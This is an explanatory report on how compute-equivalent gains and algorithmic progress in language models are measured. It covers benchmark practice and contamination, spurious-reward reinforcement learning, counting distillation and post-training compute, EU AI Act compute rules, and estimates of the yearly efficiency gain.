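Newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. At LLaMA's rate of 5.6 points per doubling of compute, the MMLU lead is equivalent to using about 2.5 times as much compute. If a researcher applied a useless enhancement to a typical newer model and compared it with older ones, the enhancement would appear to provide that same 2.5-fold gain.

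The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data before testing it. They used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Each model went through the data three times, which took very little compute compared with pretraining.

Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared. A more detailed version of the regression puts the remaining lead at −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K result is compatible with a remaining lead of about 6 points, but not with one near 19.

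To test whether practice alone could create such a lead, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the larger older models on the same data. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones. This lead also disappeared when all the models received the full practice. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and GSM8K score. It was right 73.9% of the time with the original older models and 52.5% of the time with the fine-tuned copies. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

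Splitting models by training language instead of date also produces a lead. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese text beat mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and giving all the models the same fine-tuning removed this difference too. The main result also held for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, although their initial gap was smaller.

Practice can determine whether a compute-equivalent estimate is possible. Before practice, every model in the Pythia family scored about as well as guessing on MMLU, so its scores gave no usable curve of performance against compute. Afterwards, Pythia followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Without practice, the older models as a group began to score above chance at around 10²² FLOP. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to do so at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so near that threshold practice had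 about the same effect as using 17 times as much compute.

These results suggest that training on the test task explains much of the difference in efficiency that Ruan measured between model families. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that it also explains part of the advantage of "high-quality" corpora. The DCLM team, for example, used a popular fine-tuning dataset as a reference for choosing web pages.

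Data and model design may have kept improving even though the lead disappeared. Many newer models are trained on far more text than is compute-optimal. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 29 for Llama 2 70B. The two models used similar amounts of compute and performed about equally well, so other improvements may have compensated for Llama 3 8B's inefficient split between parameters and tokens.

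### The same questions in two formats

Newer models might have led because test questions had leaked into their training data. To investigate this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used ARC and HellaSwag, which normally have a different format from MMLU. The testing program checks which of four possible answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing the model a list of the answers. In this format, known as cloze, newer models had no significant lead.

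The researchers then listed the four answers in the prompt and had each model pick one, as in MMLU. The newer models led by roughly as much as they had on MMLU. Fine-tuning all the models on the multiple-choice practice questions removed this lead.

The questions and correct answers were the same in both formats. If newer models had memorised the answers, they should have rated those answers as more likely continuations and led in the cloze format too. Their lead appeared only when the options were listed, which suggests it came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

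The reverse experiment gave a matching result. When the researchers put MMLU into cloze format, the newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant. This is weaker evidence against contamination, because a model that had memorised MMLU's answers as letters would also lose its advantage in that format.

Neither experiment is conclusive for GSM8K, which isn't multiple-choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues quote the maintainers of Hugging Face's model leaderboard, who reported that some fine-tuning datasets included GSM8K.

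### Benchmarks where part of the lead remained

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the models on five harder benchmarks, using the practice data they had chosen for MMLU and GSM8K. The initial leads in this table are percentages of the difference between the best and worst models, which makes easy and hard tests more comparable.

| Benchmark | Newer models' initial lead | Lead after common fine-tuning |
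|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.3% | Near zero |
| GSM8K | 25.0% | Near zero |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 14.5% | At most 0.2 points |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 12.1% | At most 0.2 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 9.7% | 1.5 points, not significant |
| MMLU Pro | 13.7% | 2.4 points, significant |
| MATH, hardest level | 10.0% | More than 1 point, significant |

The GPQA and MuSR results are further evidence that practice matters apart from contamination. The leaderboard's maintainers considered both unlikely to be contaminated, because GPQA's questions are behind an access barrier and MuSR was new. Newer models still had a large lead on both, but the lead disappeared after fine-tuning.

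The adjustment removed only 19% of the newer models' lead on MMLU Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems. Either newer models have a real advantage on these tests or the practice data didn't match them closely enough. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while the practice questions mostly had four. Cutting MMLU Pro to four options reduced the remaining lead to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant, so the mismatch explains at least part of the lead that remained on MMLU Pro.

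### What the adjustment assumes

The adjustment assumes that the benefit of practice has a ceiling, and that the fine-tuning brings every model to that ceiling. Otherwise, models that had practised during pretraining would keep an advantage. Older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which suggests that they reached the ceiling there. The adjustment also assumes that practice after pretraining has about the same effect as practice during it.

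With the standard settings, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of several newer models, including Qwen 2 and Llama 3 8B, so the researchers used a smaller learning rate for those. As a check, they then gave each newer model whichever of five learning rates produced its best MMLU score and left the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models only went from trailing by 0.5 points to leading by 0.5, so poor settings don't explain the MMLU result.

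Even when these assumptions hold, the adjustment may erase a real difference. If a developer teaches a model multistep arithmetic during pretraining, anyone who uses the model benefits from that ability. Comparing models after giving them the same fine-tuning measures how well each performs once trained for the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this the more useful comparison, because people rarely use base models without adapting them first.

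Whether to give both models the same additional training before measuring a compute-equivalent gain depends on the enhancement. Fine-tuning GPT-J and GPT-3 on arithmetic could make Toolformer's calculator look less valuable, because both models would need it less. If the enhancement is itself fine-tuning, as with Orca, giving both models the same training might remove the effect the researcher wants to measure. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite Orca's dataset as one of those that contain benchmarks' training questions or derive partly from them, so some of Orca's near-tie with ChatGPT may come from practice on similar questions.

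The method also requires access to the models' weights (their trained parameters). OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-3, ChatGPT or GPT-4, so outside researchers can't fine-tune them this way to correct the estimates for Toolformer, Orca and LATS. With open models, the main obstacle is computing time. Fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 processor-hours, 25 times as long as testing them.

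Agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to work through a long task, are probably harder to adjust. Suitable practice tasks can be scarce or expensive to make. The command-line dataset has only 1,535, compared with the 600,000 problems used for GSM8K. Scores also depend on the software that connects the model to its tools, so practice with one version could favour models whose developers used something similar. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't test any agentic benchmarks, so it is unclear whether their data requirements or the ceiling assumption would apply to them.

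### When pretraining data change the gain itself

Pretraining data can affect the enhancement's true gain, g, as well as the efficiency of each family. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the same fine-tuning helped older models much more than newer ones, which had probably already received similar training. A researcher who treated that fine-tuning as an enhancement would find a large gain for the older models and a small gain for the newer ones, even if each comparison stayed within a single family.

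A more surprising example comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, but replaced the correct rewards with increasingly uninformative ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

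| What earned a reward | Improvement on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random or incorrect rewards, although correct rewards did improve OLMo.

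Other researchers have found similar differences with noisy rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% with accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

Shao and colleagues think that the training brings out habits the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, though it could not run the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and its other answers were right much less often. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers.

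A change of prompt supports this explanation. Shao and colleagues made each model begin its answer by saying it would solve the problem using Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6 and OLMo2-7B's by 1.2. The same prompting method would have a large compute-equivalent gain in one model family and lower performance in another.

The training algorithm, GRPO, may explain why random rewards have any effect. It compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. With random rewards, the increases and decreases in probability should cancel out on average. But GRPO also limits how far a token's probability can move in one round, which is called clipping. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches it at 0.6, but a token with a probability of 0.85 never does, because its limit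 would be 1.02. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry favours whatever the model was already likely to write. In their runs without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

### Memorised problems or existing skills?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute most of Qwen's improvement with random rewards to contamination in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and measured how often the models reproduced the rest exactly. The table shows these rates as percentages.

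| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (new problems) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is very hard to explain unless many of the problems were in Qwen's training data.

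Wu and colleagues then trained the models on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked into earlier training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable improvements, and reversing the correct rewards quickly made the model worse. They conclude that random rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

This is strong evidence that contamination contributes to the MATH-500 result, but the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in other ways. It consists of long calculations with no problem to interpret, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for answers close to the correct one. A behavior that helps with competition problems might not help with these calculations.

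Shao and colleagues' own results on newer problems also fit the contamination explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, all rewards except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, though, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly found only a marginal improvement on LiveMathBench. It reports signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B but none in the Llama and OLMo models tested.

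Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree that contamination is the whole explanation. They report that random rewards also improved some models in the Llama and QwQ families. They also dispute the role of clipping, which they say makes a model's answers more uniform but doesn't itself provide a useful learning signal. But they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

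*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from pretraining and one from the later mid-training stage. Both were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. Something the model acquired between the two stages must therefore have mattered.

Contamination probably explains much of the improvement on MATH-500, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Both main explanations, that pretraining supplied memorised answers or that it supplied a useful habit, pose the same problem for compute-equivalent estimates. The measured gain depends on that pretraining and may not carry over to another model family. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that even large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

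### The starting score also matters

Some of the improvement may come from testing the original model badly. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat format than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only raised its score to what it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with example questions or a request to reason step by step, since neither requires training.

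*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a page by the researchers behind the random-reward experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. That would bring the model from 49.4% to 68.8%. Training with correct rewards brought it to 78.5%, which is 9.7 points above the better-prompted model, a third of the published 29.1-point gain.

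Converting these scores into compute makes the difference much larger. If every tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 15 points on MATH-500, a 29.1-point improvement gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(29.1/15) ≈ 87, while a 9.7-point one gives 10^(9.7/15) ≈ 4.4.

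## How should compute spent outside pretraining be counted?

The compute-equivalent gain is a ratio of pretraining compute. Pretraining compute was a good summary of what went into a model as long as pretraining used nearly all of the compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute in most cases and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They advised regulators to count only pretraining, arguing that fine-tuning barely changed the total and that the known scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute alone.

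Developers now spend more of their compute outside pretraining. They train models on text that other models generated and with long runs of reinforcement learning, and many finished models generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A ratio of pretraining compute leaves out the compute used for all of this.

### Distilled models and synthetic data

A distilled model's score depends partly on its teacher, and how much of the teacher's compute to count is a choice. The Orca estimate, for instance, included none of the compute behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

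Suppose a developer trains a student with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The teacher has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher then generates 10 billion tokens of worked answers for the student. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, because there is no backward pass, so the answers require 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Fine-tuning the student on them takes another 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

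After fine-tuning, the student performs as well as a larger model from the same family that was trained without a teacher, using 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Assume also that the teacher generates a trillion tokens for all its users over its lifetime, so the answers used to fine-tune the student are 1% of its output.

| What counts towards the student | Total (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 8.4 × 10²² | 10 |
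| Its own training and the generation of the answers | 8.6 × 10²² | 9.8 |
| The same, plus 1% of the teacher's training | 1.5 × 10²³ | 5.6 |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.13 |

The first two rows suit a developer who already has access to a teacher and wants to know how much compute distillation saves. The last row suits someone asking how much compute it would take to produce the student from scratch. By that measure, distillation wastes compute unless the teacher is also useful for other things. Counting the whole teacher can also inflate a forecaster's total across many models, because ten students of one teacher would each include the same 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

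A proportional share avoids the double counting, but it depends on how much other people use the teacher. If the teacher's total output doubles after the student is finished, the student's share falls to 0.5% and the gain rises from 5.6 to 7.2, although neither the student nor the larger model has changed. Outsiders also rarely know a commercial model's total output.

The cost of generating the answers hardly matters in this example because they are a small part of the student's training text. With synthetic pretraining data it can be the largest item. If the teacher had written all 2 trillion tokens, generating them would have cost 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times as much as training the student on them. For a student that sees each token once, the ratio of generation to training cost is

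r × N_T / (3 × N_S),

where N_T and N_S are the parameter counts of teacher and student, and r is the number of tokens generated for each one kept. A developer who uses a teacher ten times the student's size and keeps one answer in ten spends about 33 times as much compute on writing the data as on learning from it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) avoids this question by leaving out distilled models. The paper combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability scale and uses it to estimate algorithmic progress. The estimate depends on the relationship between capability and the compute of a model's final training run. Distillation or large amounts of synthetic data could change this relationship by adding the benefit of compute spent outside that run. A distilled model would then look unusually efficient, and gains from the teacher's compute would be counted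 as algorithmic progress.

Distilled small models would also make compute look less useful within a family, because they would score too close to the larger models and flatten the curve of capability against compute. LLaMA 3.1, one of the three families that Ho and colleagues used, has such a flat curve. They could not explain it, because as far as they know, Meta did not distill the smaller models. Excluding distilled models only works if developers disclose the distillation, and synthetic data in pretraining is even harder to detect from outside.

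### The share that goes to reinforcement learning

Until about September 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The techniques behind reasoning models then made it worthwhile to spend far more on post-training, because tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and much cheaper. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than another year.

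The larger the share of compute spent outside pretraining, the more a ratio of pretraining compute overstates the saving. Suppose reinforcement learning lets a model reach a given score with a tenth of the pretraining compute, and uses r times as much compute as the remaining pretraining. Total compute then falls by a factor of 10/(1 + r). This factor is 9.9 at r = 0.01, so leaving out reinforcement learning barely changes the result, but it drops to 5 at r = 1.

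Token counts can understate the compute spent outside pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and then trains on them, which takes about 6. The usual formula, 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, covers only the training step. It therefore misses at least a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute, and more if the developer discards some answers before training.

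The most recent evidence on how best to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning comes from small experimental models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) fixes a total compute budget and varies the share used for reinforcement learning. It reports that for a model with 20 million parameters, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, pretraining took priority because reinforcement learning could do little with a weak starting model.

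The trend did not continue unchanged in larger models. Their chance of getting a problem right at least once in 16 attempts hardly improved with more reinforcement learning and sometimes fell, so extra pretraining could be the better use of compute. That measure may understate the benefit of reinforcement learning, which can make a model's first answer more reliable without widening the range of problems it can ever solve. The experiment shows which split of compute worked best for these models, but not how companies divide compute for their largest ones. Epoch AI's figures on that division are estimates and a year old, and the share was changing quickly.

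### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each GPT model before GPT-5 probably took more training compute than the one before it. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI's exact figures are unknown.

This is because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. By a rough estimate, new post-training techniques gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, a model using the new techniques could match it with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

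This doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped there, since it could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 or kept training the smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI points to limited time and data. Scaling up post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a big model, and good training tasks, which people first have to design. Competitors were also ahead in areas such as coding, so OpenAI had reason to release what it had.

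Ranking by training compute therefore puts GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the wrong order. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, scores 2.65, a gap about equal to a year of progress among leading models. Training compute is also a poor guide to the capability of some other models. Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that without clearly beating its rivals.

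The order changes again if the count includes experiments. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The final training run is the right count for forecasting the compute needed to repeat a known training method. An estimate of the compute needed to develop that method has to include experiments, though much of the compute used for them also benefits other models.

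### s1 and o1-preview

OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, and many groups tried to reproduce its results. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest method that would work. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model.

The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. If each processor ran at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the fine-tuning used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining a model of this size takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens, and Muennighoff and colleagues say that pretraining spans trillions of tokens. The fine-tuning therefore added less than a ten-thousandth to the model's training compute.

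They also controlled how long the model reasons, with a method they call budget forcing. If the model reasons for too long, the program inserts the marker that ends its reasoning, and the model has to answer. If it tries to stop too soon, the program removes that marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
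|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| Gemini Flash Thinking (the teacher) | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |

The paper's abstract gives s1's relative lead over o1-preview in competition mathematics as up to 27%. In absolute terms, the lead on AIME is 12 points, or fewer than four of the 30 problems. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two versions of their own model on AIME, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points, so chance could account for a 12-point lead. On GPQA, s1 trails o1-preview by nearly 14 points, so the two models are comparable in mathematics at most.

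Even in that comparison, fine-tuning is only one of the differences between the models. The base model already scored within 1.5 points of o1-preview on MATH-500, so there was almost no gap on that benchmark for fine-tuning to close. Wu and colleagues also found that smaller Qwen2.5 models could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory. Muennighoff and colleagues removed overlapping questions from their fine-tuning data but could not control Qwen's pretraining data. They suggest the fine-tuning worked because Qwen had already learned to reason in pretraining, and the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. If that is right, the same examples would help a model with different pretraining much less.

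The teacher model also matters. On AIME, s1 comes within one problem of its teacher, Gemini. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a later version, s1.1, that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning instead. Muennighoff and colleagues call s1.1 better than s1.

Choosing the examples also took compute that isn't counted in the 26 minutes. Gemini solved about 59,000 questions, of which 1,000 were kept. Two Qwen models attempted the questions so that the researchers could discard the easy ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts. The selection seems to have helped, since training on 1,000 randomly chosen solutions gave an AIME score of 36.7%, compared with 50.0% for the selected ones in the same test.

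OpenAI describes its method for training o1-preview as large-scale reinforcement learning, but it has not published the model's training compute. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the ratio of o1-preview's compute to s1's. They can't even confirm that o1-preview took more compute than s1, which the method of Davidson and colleagues requires.

The comparison of s1 with its own base model is much cleaner. Fine-tuning and budget forcing together added 30 points on AIME, 9 on MATH-500 and nearly 11 on GPQA. Fine-tuning accounted for about 23 of the 30 points on AIME, and budget forcing for about 7. Expressing these gains as compute would require scores from larger Qwen2.5 models without the fine-tuning. Even then, the result would depend on the 1,000 Gemini solutions used for fine-tuning, so it would not show what a developer without such a teacher model could achieve.

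### Reasoning at the time of use

The remaining difference between s1 and o1-preview is how long they reason. The published comparison does not control for reasoning length, which affects scores without changing training compute.

At its best AIME score, s1 used about 7,300 tokens of reasoning per problem. With 32 billion parameters and 2 operations per parameter for each token, that is about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per problem. Adding this to the training compute requires an assumption about how many problems the model will solve. The reasoning compute is negligible on a 30-problem test, exceeds the fine-tuning compute after about 26,000 problems, and equals the compute for pretraining on a trillion tokens after about 400 million. The total would then depend mainly on how much the model is used.

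A researcher could instead give both models the same amount of compute per question. Muennighoff and colleagues came close to this by letting the base Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and taking the most common answer. The base model still didn't catch up with s1, so s1's advantage does not come only from generating more text. But repeated attempts may be a poor use of the extra compute, and a better method might have closed more of the gap.

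An equal limit on tokens can also be unfair, because some models reach it before they give an answer. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Making the model answer at the limit, instead of cutting it off, raised its accuracy by 56.2 points on GPQA and 8.9 points on AIME. The weights and the limit were identical, so a compute-equivalent gain estimated from the GPQA scores would be enormous but would reflect only a change in the testing procedure.

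Training can also tailor a model to one token limit. The researchers trained the same model to solve problems within 4,000 tokens, which improved its accuracy at that length but reduced the benefit of longer reasoning. Forcing the trained model to continue did not restore that benefit. Which version looks better, and by how much, may therefore depend on the limit the tester chooses.

### How the European Union counts

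Regulators have had to settle some of these questions because legal duties depend on the answer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what compute to include in that total. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base enforcement on their interpretation of the Act.

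For distillation, the guidelines come close to the second row of the worked example. Developers need not count the compute that trained the teacher, but they should count the compute used to generate its outputs, including discarded ones, unless the outputs are publicly accessible. Public outputs are exempt because they may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. If a developer starts from another model's weights, the compute that trained those weights counts in full.

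The way synthetic data is counted can decide whether a model crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a company trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A quarter of those tokens are synthetic. To produce them, the company used a model with 500 billion active parameters to generate 6 trillion tokens, then discarded half. That took another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to 1.32 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If the same synthetic text had been publicly available, generating it would not count, and the total would be 7.2 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The gap between the two totals is much wider than the 30% error that the European Commission allows in estimates.

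The guidelines use two definitions of training compute. They use the broad one when assessing systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, they count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which appears to exclude compute used to generate synthetic data.

Under a separate rule for later modifications, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. By the estimate above, s1's fine-tuning used at most 1/5,000 of that threshold, yet the model's AIME score roughly doubled. Its gains on three reasoning tests show that the compute used for a modification can be a poor guide to its effect, though they don't prove that the model's risks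 changed.

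## What do these differences do to estimates of algorithmic progress and to forecasts?

A difference in efficiency between two model families distorts the result when a researcher is measuring one enhancement, but it is what a researcher needs to measure when estimating how quickly AI methods improve overall. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's models need a third of the compute that last year's did, algorithmic progress is 3x a year, whether the saving comes from architecture, training data or fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that reviews the published estimates, uses the term "software progress" instead because much of the saving may come from better data.

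Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so a researcher has to decide how much of the models' improvement to credit to each. Companies also differ in efficiency at any one time, so a new model from an efficient company can look like progress by the whole field.

### Separating compute from methods

Suppose that each year the best models gain 0.55 points on some capability scale and their training compute grows fivefold. If a fivefold increase in compute adds 0.3 points, better methods account for the other 0.25. If it adds only 0.2, they account for 0.35. We can't tell which is right from the scores of leading models, because nobody has trained a model with the methods of 2020 and the compute of 2025.

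Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the effect of compute within model families, where the methods stay the same. Their capability scale comes from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model with capability C scores σ(α × (C − D)) on a benchmark, where D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, including models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates.

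They then relate a model's capability C_m to its training compute F_m:

C_m = k × log F_m + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, b is the quality of the model's methods, and the logarithm is natural. The calculation has three steps:

1. Plot capability against log compute within three families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each) and average the slopes. This gives k = 0.168.
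2. Use that k to calculate b for every model.
3. Measure how fast b rises among the models that were the most capable when they came out. This gives Δb = 0.297 a year.

To get the same improvement from compute alone, log F_m would have to rise by Δb/k. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(Δb/k) = exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

This central estimate leaves out distilled models. Including them, and adding the Qwen2.5 family to the calculation of k, gives about 5x.

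### The answer depends on the family

The estimate changes a great deal if k comes from only one of the three families. The last two columns give the yearly fall in compute, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Family used for k | k | Δb per year | Among the most capable models | Among the models with the best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2–10) | 8x (6–10) |
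| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1–10) | 4x (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7–50) | 30x (20–40) |

Ho and colleagues give the overall range as 1x to 50x. They are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but have no strong reason to exclude it.

The slope matters so much because it enters the calculation twice. A lower k credits less of the observed improvement to compute, which leaves a larger Δb for methods. Dividing by the lower k then turns each point of Δb into more compute. If capability rises by s points a year while compute grows by a factor of g, the yearly gain is

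exp(s/k)/g.

Ho and colleagues found a capability trend of s = 0.55 among leading models. With that value and g = 5, the formula gives about 5x for k = 0.168, 3x for k = 0.20 and 20x for k = 0.12. All three estimates use the same capability trend and differ only in the assumed benefit of compute, k.

Mixing families when estimating k can make the slope too steep, as can happen with the curve fitted to OpenAI's GPT series. When Ho and colleagues fitted a single line to all models with known training compute, the slope rose to 0.22 and the estimate for the most capable models fell to 2.7x a year. Fitting compute and release date together gave 20x, but the two rise together, so this regression has little information to separate their effects.

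All these versions also assume that k stays constant over time. If new methods make extra compute more useful, as experiments with transformers and LSTMs suggest, the yearly gain depends on scale. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this.

### Earlier and faster estimates

For years, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was about 3x a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, which analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports their result as required pretraining compute halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2x to 6x from a 2024 study, but Epoch AI reports that a recalculation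 with updated data widened the interval for the 2024 estimate to 1.5x to 64x.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The post calls this catch-up progress. It bases the estimate on the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

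For each of several score thresholds, the author listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope is 16x a year. The mean, weighted by the author's confidence in each threshold, is 57x, rounded to 60x in the title.

The results for individual thresholds range from 2x to about 30,000x a year. The highest comes from six models released within seven months, starting with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later, with much less estimated compute. The two companies differed in efficiency; as the MIRI post acknowledges, the field didn't make a tenfold improvement in that week.

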